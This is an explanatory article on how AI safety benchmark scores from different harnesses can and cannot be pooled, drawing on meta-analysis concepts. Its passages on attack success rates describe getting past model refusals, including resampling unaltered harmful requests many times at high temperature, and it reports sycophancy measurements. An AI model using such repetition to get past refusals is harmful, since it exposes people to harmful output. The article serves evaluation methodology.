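# Pooling AI safety evaluation results from different harnesses

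## How a safety score is produced, and what pooling scores means

Developers and outside testers measure the safety of language models largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for what counts as a good response. Some items are harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. Others test for social bias, false statements, or sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. A harness is the software that gives the items to the model and scores its responses. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, more than two dozen harnesses exist, and scores from two evaluations with the same name can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

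A run is one model tested on one benchmark through one harness. Pooling means combining the scores of several runs into one estimate with a stated uncertainty. Whether it makes sense to pool runs from different harnesses depends on how the harnesses differ, and they can differ at every step from asking the question to calculating the final percentage.

### From one item to a percentage

In an invented item modelled on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, an office has interviewed two applicants, aged 24 and 68. The question is "Who struggles with computers?" The options are (A) the younger applicant, (B) the older applicant and (C) not enough information. The unbiased response is C.

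A harness first loads the items, but not always all of them. Researchers at Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and collects their results, point out that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of infrastructure problems.

The harness then puts the item into a prompt template, the fixed wording around the question. Epoch AI compared the templates that several public code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The prompt in the harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, ends with an instruction to think step by step. The prompt in OpenAI's simple-evals library also requires a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. The wording may matter little for recent models on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one OpenAI model, the model's average score ranged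 from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain with so few questions.

The prompt may go straight to the model or pass through a scaffold, the part of a harness that wraps the model in further prompts, tools or repeated calls. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds. One of these, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, sends each one to a separate model call and merges the results. When it split multiple-choice questions, it dropped the answer options from most of those calls. Given the item above, a model in one of those calls would see only the question of who struggles with computers, without option C.

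A tester also needs access to the model, and can use the developer's own interface or, for openly released models, rent access from one of many hosting companies. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut responses off at a lower length limit than they advertised. If a response is cut off before the chosen option appears, the harness has no answer to score.

The model's response is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable next word. For models that testers reach over the internet, the default temperature is 0 in EleutherAI's harness and 0.5 in simple-evals.

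The harness uses a parser or a judge to turn the response into a verdict. A parser is a fixed rule that extracts the answer from the text, for instance by searching for a letter in brackets. A judge is a second model that labels the response safe or unsafe, or right or wrong. Judges can differ widely on the same responses. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had thirteen open models each write one response to every request in five safety benchmarks, then scored all the responses with each benchmark's judge and instructions. On the ForbiddenQuestions requests, that benchmark's own judge labelled 97% of responses unsafe. StrongREJECT's scoring procedure gave about 45%, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions judge labels nearly any answer unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's looks for specific harmful detail.

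Turning the verdict into an item score may require a cut-off. HEx-PHI's judge grades harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted grades of 4 and 5 as unsafe. A tester who also counted 3s as unsafe could report a higher unsafe rate from the same grades.

Finally, the harness averages the item scores. If it runs each item several times, it can score the item by the mean of the attempts, by the majority result, or as a success if any attempt succeeds. *Best Practice* (2026) points out that this choice affects what the score measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote the document for third-party testers.

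### The two scores of LLaMA 65B

A much-cited case of disagreement between harnesses involves MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that covers 57 subjects. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that this largest model answered 63.4% of MMLU questions correctly. Later that year, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed a far lower MMLU score for the same model.

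Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's researchers looked for the cause by running a set of models through three implementations of MMLU: the original code from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, the version in Stanford University's HELM harness, and the version in EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% in the original code, 63.7% in HELM and 48.8% in EleutherAI's harness. Later accounts, including *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), give the model's two reported scores as 63.7 and 48.8. The higher figure is the HELM result, which is slightly above the score in Meta's paper.

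The prompts were nearly alike. All three implementations showed the model five solved examples before each question. The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI's harness left out. HELM and EleutherAI's harness wrote "Question" before the question, and EleutherAI's also put "Choices" above the options.

The scoring methods had less in common. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the model's answer, even when some other token was more probable. HELM had the model write its most probable token and marked the answer wrong unless that token was the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete option, letter and text together, by adding the logarithms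 of its tokens' probabilities. A model that gave the correct letter the highest probability could therefore still be marked wrong if the wording of another option made that option more probable overall.

| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
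| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

*MMLU scores in per cent, from Hugging Face's comparison.*

LLaMA 65B scored 14.9 points lower on MMLU in EleutherAI's harness than in HELM, and Falcon-40B scored 4.4 points lower, but GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7.7 points higher. No single correction would therefore convert one harness's scores into the other's. The ranking also changed, with Falcon-40B beating LLaMA 65B only in EleutherAI's harness. Because Hugging Face compared whole implementations, its figures can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, so a score from "MMLU in EleutherAI's harness" can come from either of two procedures, depending on its date.

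### Runs as studies

Medical researchers have long had to deal with studies of the same question that reach different results. In the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for reviews of medical evidence, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) defines meta-analysis as the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. It is usually a weighted average. With drug trials, for example, the analyst averages each trial's estimate of the drug's effect, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The combined estimate is usually more precise than that of any single trial. The analyst can also measure how much the trials' results differ and look for reasons. Deeks and colleagues caution that meta-analysis can be seriously misleading when analysts neglect differences between the studies or biases within them.

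For benchmarks, each run takes the place of a study, and averaging the runs may not be valid. In the LLaMA case, the MMLU score was 63.7 on one harness and 48.8 on another. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions accounts for less than one point in either score. The plain average is about 56, and a formula that allows only for this chance would give it a margin of error of under a point. The average would then look very precise, although it matches neither harness's score.

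That formula is based on the assumption that every study estimates the same quantity. Analysts can instead assume that the studies estimate different but related quantities, and estimate both the mean of those quantities and how much they vary around it. This approach suits harnesses better, but the mean may still not be useful, because nobody chose the few harnesses as a sample of a larger set.

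### Who would use a pooled score

According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the main users of safety scores are developers, who cite them in the system cards they publish with new models; independent auditors, who rely on them when advising on deployment; and regulators, who increasingly build them into frameworks such as the EU AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside testers to check early results against the developer's published figures, because a large discrepancy may mean that a hosting company is serving a faulty copy of the model. This check works only if the two scores are comparable. Researchers want large collections of results to study trends, but Batzner and colleagues observe that such studies are usually limited to results that someone can reproduce.

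Users do not all read a score the same way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes how people read one score as a property of the model when papers compare models, as a sign of the field's progress on the benchmark, and as a forecast of a deployed agent's performance when a company decides what to use.

The alternative to pooling is to rerun every model in one harness, but this is expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks for tasks such as coding and web navigation, at about $40,000. Running it eight times to show how reliable the results are would cost roughly $320,000. A developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for much the same evaluation. Batzner and colleagues estimated that reproducing the roughly 230,000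 results in their shared database would cost between $4,000, with a very cheap model and no judge, and $370,000, with an expensive model and a judge. They call the lower figure unrealistic, and even the higher one leaves out agents and repeated runs.

Money would not remove every obstacle. Some scoring methods, such as that of the original MMLU code, need the model's probabilities, and Hugging Face notes that companies do not always expose these for their closed models. Even a complete set of scores from one harness would depend on how that harness works. If everybody had adopted EleutherAI's early MMLU code, they would all have agreed on 48.8. Common practice is also some way off. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026.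 The international network's guidance, published in July, does not cover tests of refusal.

### Level, ranking and change

People who pool scores may want to know a model's level (the actual rate at which it responds unsafely), how models rank, or how far apart they are, and harness differences do not affect these equally. Suppose 20% of model P's responses and 30% of model Q's are scored unsafe under one harness, and 50% and 60% under another. The two figures for P's level are incompatible, but P ranks as safer than Q under both harnesses, by ten percentage points each time.

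A regulator needs the level to set a maximum unsafe rate. Of the three, the level is the most sensitive to the harness, because every stage from template to average can raise or lower it. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the range from 12% to 97% came from the scoring stages alone.

A buyer often needs only a ranking. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a typical case in which a team must decide which of several candidate models is safer for its own language and sector. A harness can distort scores without changing the ranking, but sometimes it changes the ranking too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under each combination of requests and scoring procedure, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions judge because it barely separated the models. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. The least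 stable models were in the middle of the table, where a buyer with several decent candidates would be looking.

The third aim is to measure the effect of a change, such as whether an update made a model safer. A developer can run the old and new versions through the same harness and subtract one score from the other, which cancels anything the harness adds equally to both. The result resembles the difference between treated and untreated groups in a medical trial. Meta-analysts mostly pool differences of this kind, so their methods apply most directly to this aim.

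The cancellation fails when the harness affects the two versions unequally. If a judge already labels 97% of responses unsafe, the safety score can barely fall further, even if the model gets worse. Gringras's experiment, which added a scaffold instead of updating a model, shows that an average effect can conceal large differences between models. Across six models and four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). On the sycophancy items, however, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and that of Meta's Llama 4 rose by 18.8.

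## When two scores measure the same quantity

A pooled score has a clear meaning only if the runs behind it measure the same quantity or closely related ones. In "Do not start here!", the opening section of the Cochrane Handbook's chapter on meta-analysis, Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to settle the question, and to decide which data would be meaningful to analyse, before calculating anything. For benchmark runs, this means finding out exactly what each harness's percentage measures.

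### Estimands

Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity that a researcher wants to estimate. One drug trial can have several possible estimands. If some patients stop taking the drug halfway, researchers could estimate the effect of prescribing it, including to patients who give up, or the effect of taking it for the full period. ICH, a body that harmonises rules for medicines across countries, therefore asks researchers to account for such events when they describe the estimand, in a guideline that the FDA publishes in the United States.

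*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapted this framework to AI. Its estimands have four parts: the scope (which population of cases the claim covers), the handling of data (including missing data), the metric, and the aggregation method. For a refusal benchmark, a full description might be "the share of English-language harmful requests to which the model gives usable instructions, counting cut-off responses as safe, with one response per request and equal weight for every request". Two harnesses that both report an "unsafe rate" could differ on any of these points.

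Even one average from one harness can estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that the agency released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates are much the same, but the margin of error for generalized accuracy must also allow for chance in the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

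### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a test counts the model as having complied. Testers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one way of getting around refusals works better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the published rates often do not support such conclusions, and set two conditions for a meaningful comparison.

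The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands must be comparable. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the figures do not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. A significance test would not reveal the problem because it accounts only for chance variation.

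The second condition, measurement validity, requires each score to validly measure its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the test. In practice, evaluators use a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution, and either can be a poor substitute. A judge that makes more errors on one model's responses than on another's can create a difference where none exists. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 requests intended to violate AI companies' usage policies, including ten on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly break it, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high rate on these requests is therefore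 weak evidence of how often a model breaks the policy.

Using the same harness for every run does not guarantee either condition. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's items, the benchmark measures something different for the new model than for the old one, even though the procedure is identical. A common procedure is also not always necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where testers need one definition but different procedures for English and French. Two harnesses could likewise measure the same quantity with different procedures.

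Pooling can require more estimands to match than comparison does. A tester comparing two models needs two scores with matching estimands, but an analyst pooling the levels from ten harnesses needs all ten estimands to match or be closely related.

### One response against any of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison of two attack success rates that were counted differently. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 89% for their own method on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older method. They generated one response per request for the older method and 392 for their own, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model chose the most promising of the 392, and the request counted as a success if the judge labelled that response harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, this procedure gave rates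 only modestly lower than counting a success whenever the judge labelled any of the responses harmful. The 89% is therefore, in effect, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

The effect of the extra tries is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that one response to a given request succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − p. If the model generates K responses independently, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, or (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

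1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a request succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), the probability of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 1 − (0.99)^392, or about 98%, so the request almost always counts as a success.

| Success rate of one response | Any of 4 | Any of 50 | Any of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

*Probability of at least one success, from the formula above.*

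The formula applies to one request at a time, so it cannot convert one published average into another. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of requests when each request is tried once. The first has a 20% chance of complying with any given request on each try, while the second always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. With 50 tries per request, the first model's rate rises to nearly 100%, while the second's stays at 20%. To convert the average, an analyst would need to know how the chance of compliance varies from request to request.

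Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they took 49 responses per request under each sampling setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes large over 49 tries.

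Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods of getting around refusals with a baseline that sent each request unaltered. The methods had about 50 tries per request, while the baseline had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88. To test how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to this model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and counted a request as a success if any try succeeded. The success rate was 0.83, while most of the 17 methods had scored below 0.6. Much of the methods' apparent advantage over the baseline could therefore come from the number of tries. The comparison between the two studies is loose because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, although they expected the two judges to agree on most responses.

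Extra tries raise scores on ordinary tasks too. Wei-Jung Huang (2026) looked at tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* Counting a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over a single attempt.

The one-response rate describes what happens when somebody asks once, and the any-of-K rate describes what somebody can obtain by asking repeatedly. A developer deciding whether to limit repeated requests might want both, but a pooled average of the two would describe neither situation.

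Two scores with the same label may measure different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that two papers use the term "Top-1" in different ways. One counts a request as a success if any of several prompt variants works on it. The other calculates a separate success rate for each variant and reports the highest. Suppose there are 100 requests and two variants, one of which works only on the first 30 requests and the other only on the next 30. The score is 60% under the first definition and 30% under the second.

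### A difference that arithmetic can remove

Some scores look just as incompatible but differ only in their units. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. To calculate it, they divide the model's total loss (its prediction error) on the text by the text's length, then raise e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of the result. Batzner and colleagues compared an evaluation script that measures length in tokens with a harness that measures it in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total loss gave a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

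If L is the total loss, per-token perplexity is e^(L / number of tokens) and per-word perplexity is e^(L / number of words). Per-word perplexity is therefore per-token perplexity raised to the power of the number of tokens per word, so anyone who knows both counts can convert one into the other. Llama-2-7B's scores of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word imply about 1.28 tokens per word.

The conversion must use each model's own counts, because models divide text into tokens differently. Batzner and colleagues report 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word for another model, OPT-6.7B, which implies only about 1.05 tokens per word. Adding Llama's difference of 3.33 to OPT's per-token figure would give 14.19, well above the correct 12.29.

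### Three kinds of harness difference

These cases suggest sorting harness differences by how an analyst can handle them. The analyst can convert the scores exactly, treat them as one quantity measured under different conditions, or accept that they measure different quantities.

Scores from two harnesses can be converted exactly when the harnesses measure the same thing in the same way and differ only in how they report it. For example, one harness might leave blank responses out of the unsafe rate while another counts them as safe. With 500 items, 50 blanks and 90 unsafe responses, the first reports 20% and the second 18%. A reader can calculate either figure if the report gives all three counts. An analyst can also convert an average over items into an average over categories of harm if each run's report gives results by category. Huang points out that if one of the systems has no results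 in a category, reweighting cannot supply them.

The same rule holds for measures of change. In *When Does it Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis?*, a chapter of a standard textbook, Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2009) insist that all studies in a meta-analysis use essentially the same index. If an update cuts a model's unsafe rate from 30% to 20%, one report may give a fall of ten percentage points and another a fall of one third. These two figures should not be averaged, but anyone with the original rates can calculate either index.

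Two harnesses may also measure the same quantity under different conditions, such as different prompt wordings or temperatures of 0 and 0.5. No formula converts one score into the other, but if the claim is about how the model behaves across ordinary wordings and temperatures, both scores are evidence for it. An analyst can pool them as estimates of what Deeks and colleagues call "different, yet related" effects, provided the stated uncertainty includes the variation between conditions.

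A difference between harnesses can change the quantity being measured, as when one score is based on a single response and the other on any of 392. Research on smoking offers a parallel. Some studies randomly invite smokers to a support group and measure the effect of the invitation, while others compare people who chose to join a group with people who did not. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that a single summary across both would probably not make sense, and that the analyst should first decide which question matters more. Judges can differ in the same way. The ForbiddenQuestions judge in effect measures willingness to engage, while JailbreakBench's measures something closer to useful help.

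Writing out the claim as a full sentence is a practical way to tell a change of conditions from a change of quantity. If the sentence has to mention a feature of the harness to be true, changing that feature changes the quantity. The feature is a condition if the sentence should hold whatever its value.

Whether two scores measure the same quantity can depend on the claim they are used to support. Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM benchmark in which models judge whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and their own each used 1,000 examples from the same dataset, with the same settings, but had no examples in common. A software update had changed the order of the rows from which HELM draws its sample. The new run therefore measures a different quantity if the claim is about performance on the official 1,000 examples, but an analyst could pool the two runs for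 a claim about matching products in general, because both are samples from one population.

The sorting can also depend on what testers saved. Analysts cannot calculate a one-response rate from a published any-of-392 rate, but they can from a complete log, because the share of successes among all the responses to a request estimates p directly. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough for this kind of reanalysis.

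### The model alone, or the model with its scaffold

Some differences between harnesses change the quantity being measured for one claim but not for another, and scaffolds are the clearest example. A buyer choosing a coding assistant needs the model's score in that product's scaffold, because the same model in another scaffold is a different product. A researcher asking whether one model is generally more capable than another wants a conclusion that holds across scaffolds, so each scaffold is one of many conditions for measuring the same quantity.

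| Difference between two runs | Claim about the model alone | Claim about the model with its scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token or per word | Convert exactly | Convert exactly |
| Blank responses left out or counted as safe | Convert exactly, given the counts | Convert exactly, given the counts |
| Wording of the prompt | Condition | Condition, unless the product fixes the wording |
| Scaffold | Condition | Different quantity |
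| One response or any of 392 | Different quantity | Different quantity |

The scores that Batzner and colleagues collected for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, show how much this choice matters. In the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. For the buyer of Claude Code, the relevant figure is 77.8%, and averaging it with the CORE-Agent result would make it less accurate. For a claim about the models alone, the relevant figures are the averages over both scaffolds, 60.0% for Opus 4.5 and 46.7% for Opus 4.1. But because the models' ranking reverses between the two scaffolds, these results are weak evidence about how the models would compare in a third.

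Huang argues that a claim about the model alone requires testing each model with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. Without those tests, the score describes the whole configuration, including its tools, prompts, stopping rule and budget. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab likewise treats the combination of model and scaffold as the thing that agent benchmarks test. Many published agent scores come from one scaffold per model. An analyst who pools them as model scores assumes that scaffolds matter little, but the CORE-Bench Hard results contradict this.

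### Can any two safety scores be averaged?

One objection to this sorting is that every safety benchmark measures safety, so an average of any safety scores must give some information about how safe a model is. Meta-analysts have a well-known defence of mixing. Borenstein and colleagues recount that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, when asked whether it made sense to combine studies that differ, answered that combining apples and oranges makes sense if the goal is a fruit salad. They give the example of a teaching method that some researchers tested on verbal skills and others on mathematics, and they would include both if the question is about performance in general. They also consider some diversity desirable, since it shows whether a result holds widely.

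The defence requires a question that the mixture can be used to answer, and the word "safety" does not specify one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The resulting score would be precisely defined and easy to reproduce, but it would have nothing to do with safety. A score's label is therefore not enough reason to include it in the average.

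The teaching example also has a common scale that safety levels lack. When studies use different tests, meta-analysts usually express each result as a standardised difference between two groups, such as pupils with and without the new method. A single model's unsafe rates have no comparison group, and benchmark builders have no agreed way to match difficulty across types of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a model might get a novice-level test on adult content and a graduate-level one on hate. If its unsafe rates were 40% on the first and 10% on the second, they would not show where the model is weaker, and the average of 25% would not be its general level.

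An unplanned average also depends on how many times testers happened to run each measurement. Suppose a model complies with 3% of requests on one try and with 60% in at least one of 50 tries. With one run of each measurement, the average is 31.5%. If two more testers repeat the any-of-50 measurement and get the same result, the average rises to about 46%, although the model has not changed and every measurement is accurate.

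Borenstein and colleagues worry that if analysts don't summarise a series of results, readers will tend to combine them in their heads, often misleadingly. An analyst can address this by pooling each quantity separately and publishing the estimates side by side. Anyone who needs a single number can define a composite in advance, such as the average of the one-response rate and the any-of-50 rate. The model above would then score 31.5% regardless of how many runs of each type there were. A model that complied with 30% of requests on one try and 33% in at least one of 50 would get the same score, even though someone asking only once would be ten times as likely to get a harmful answer from this second model.

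## Prompts and answer formats

A prompt template determines both the wording of the prompt and the answer format. Most claims about a model's safety should hold whether a prompt begins with "Question" or "Problem", so analysts can usually treat wording as a condition of measurement. The answer format is harder to classify because choosing from a list and writing a free answer are different tasks, and a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

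### What a template fixes

The template adds instructions such as "Answer with one letter only" or "Explain your reasoning first" to the invented item about the two job applicants. It may also add solved examples, which can vary in number, content and order. The template sets whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers and what order they appear in, so "not enough information" could come first or last.

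The template also determines how the model can answer. In the multiple-choice format, the model gets all three options and picks one. In the open-ended format, it gets only the passage and the question, and nothing suggests that the answer might be missing from the passage. The model can also write something that matches none of the options, such as a guess followed by a warning about stereotypes, and the harness needs a way to score that.

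Some templates contain mistakes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One template included a placeholder to show where the answer should go. One model copied the placeholder instead of answering, another continued the instructions, and two returned mostly empty responses. All four gave valid responses once the auditors removed the placeholder. Another benchmark told models to select the correct "answers", although the wording of some questions suggested only one. On questions with several correct answers, models selected only one option 10% to 33% of the time and got no credit. An analyst should correct or exclude such runs rather than treat the fault as another condition.

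Legitimate differences in prompts can also change scores. Berriche and colleagues tested models on identifying attackers' techniques in security reports, using prompts without solved examples, prompts with them, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The median model's score varied by 7 percentage points and the most sensitive model's by 40, partly because the harness read only the last line of each response.

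### Wording and the order of options

Some early studies found that models favour particular option letters in multiple-choice questions, and that reordering the options could change accuracy by 13% or more. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four openly released models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

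Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring caused much of this. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. When the harness took the most probable option as the answer, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote a response and a judge compared it with the correct answer, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the correlation reached only 0.50. A template can have a much smaller effect in one harness than in another, so analysts can't use the effect measured in one to correct results from the other.

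Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can score very consistently on tests of ability when the prompt or the order of the options changes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The study used three prompts: the question alone, the question with added instructions to act as an expert and follow a set method, and the question with a requirement to answer in a single letter. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and 98.7% when the options were shuffled. However, scores this close to 100% have little room to vary.

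The smaller models in the same experiment had similar total scores after shuffling, even though their answers to individual questions changed. One model's score went from 56.7% to 57.5%, but it answered 150 questions correctly only in the original order and 158 only in the new one. Ku attributes these changes to randomness in the responses rather than a preference for certain positions. An analyst could safely compare the two totals but would be wrong to assume that the model passed the same items in both runs.

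Order can matter more when questions call for a judgement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests how leading models respond to scenarios such as military escalation, and it randomises the order of the answers. In one set of two-option questions, the GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. A model unaffected by order would choose it close to 50% of the time, as all three did in another set.

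The order of the answer options also matters on tests of social bias, where the safe answer is often "unknown". *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment that put this option in each of the three positions. The model abstained on 92.6% of items when "unknown" came first, and on 95.4% and 95.2% when it was in the other two positions. Although these rates differed by less than three percentage points, the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items.

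A harness can deal with order effects by rotating the options and averaging the results, but this does not help if the options themselves reveal the answer. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers hid 400 legal questions and had three models guess from the options alone. Moving the correct option through all four positions changed the average success rates by at most 2.2 points, so the models must have been recognising the correct option's content. Wording also affects scores, which rose by 5 to 9 points in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) when the harness considered paraphrases of the correct option but not of the wrong ones.

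No prompt wording is neutral. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models are less accurate on paraphrased questions, which suggests that the published wording inflates their scores. The best template also differs between models. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the same template was best across models for only about 30% of datasets. The effect of wording can range from a fraction of a point to tens of points, so an analyst who pools results across templates has to estimate it for the models and scoring method being used.

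### The same items in two formats

Gringras measured the effect of answer format by giving models the same items with and without answer options. The 220 items came from five sources, including a control set of factual questions about AI. Five models answered every item in both formats, once directly and once through a scaffold that put the whole question to three separate calls and merged the answers, which produced 4,400 records. The scaffold hardly changed the overall results, so the figures below combine the scaffolded and direct runs.

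| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

*Safe or correct responses in per cent, from Gringras's experiment. Gaps are in percentage points and may differ by 0.1 from the rates shown because of rounding.*

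Models looked safer in the open-ended format on all three safety benchmarks and less capable on MMLU. A list of options can help a model that has only partly learned a fact, because it only has to pick out the answer. In the sycophancy test, the list also includes the answer that would please the user. Gringras suggests this could explain part of the gap, but did not test it.

The BBQ results do not fit well with the explanation that models find it easier to express doubt in their own words. On the 28 items where the passage contained the answer, so expressing doubt was unnecessary, the open-ended score was 99.3% and the multiple-choice score was 91.1%, a wider gap than for the benchmark as a whole.

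The gaps also varied from model to model.

| Model | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, open-ended | Sycophancy gap | BBQ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 | +9.2 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 | +4.2 |

*Non-sycophantic responses in per cent, and the gaps between formats in percentage points, from Gringras's experiment.*

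GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice format, 15 points ahead of Opus 4.6, but it was 15 points behind Opus 4.6 in the open-ended format.

### Why no constant converts one format into the other

No fixed number of points converts multiple-choice scores into open-ended ones across these benchmarks. The conversion requires adding 19.6 points for sycophancy but subtracting 9.2 for MMLU. Even without MMLU, adding the average gap on the three safety benchmarks, 10.0 points, would raise the BBQ score to 104.3%.

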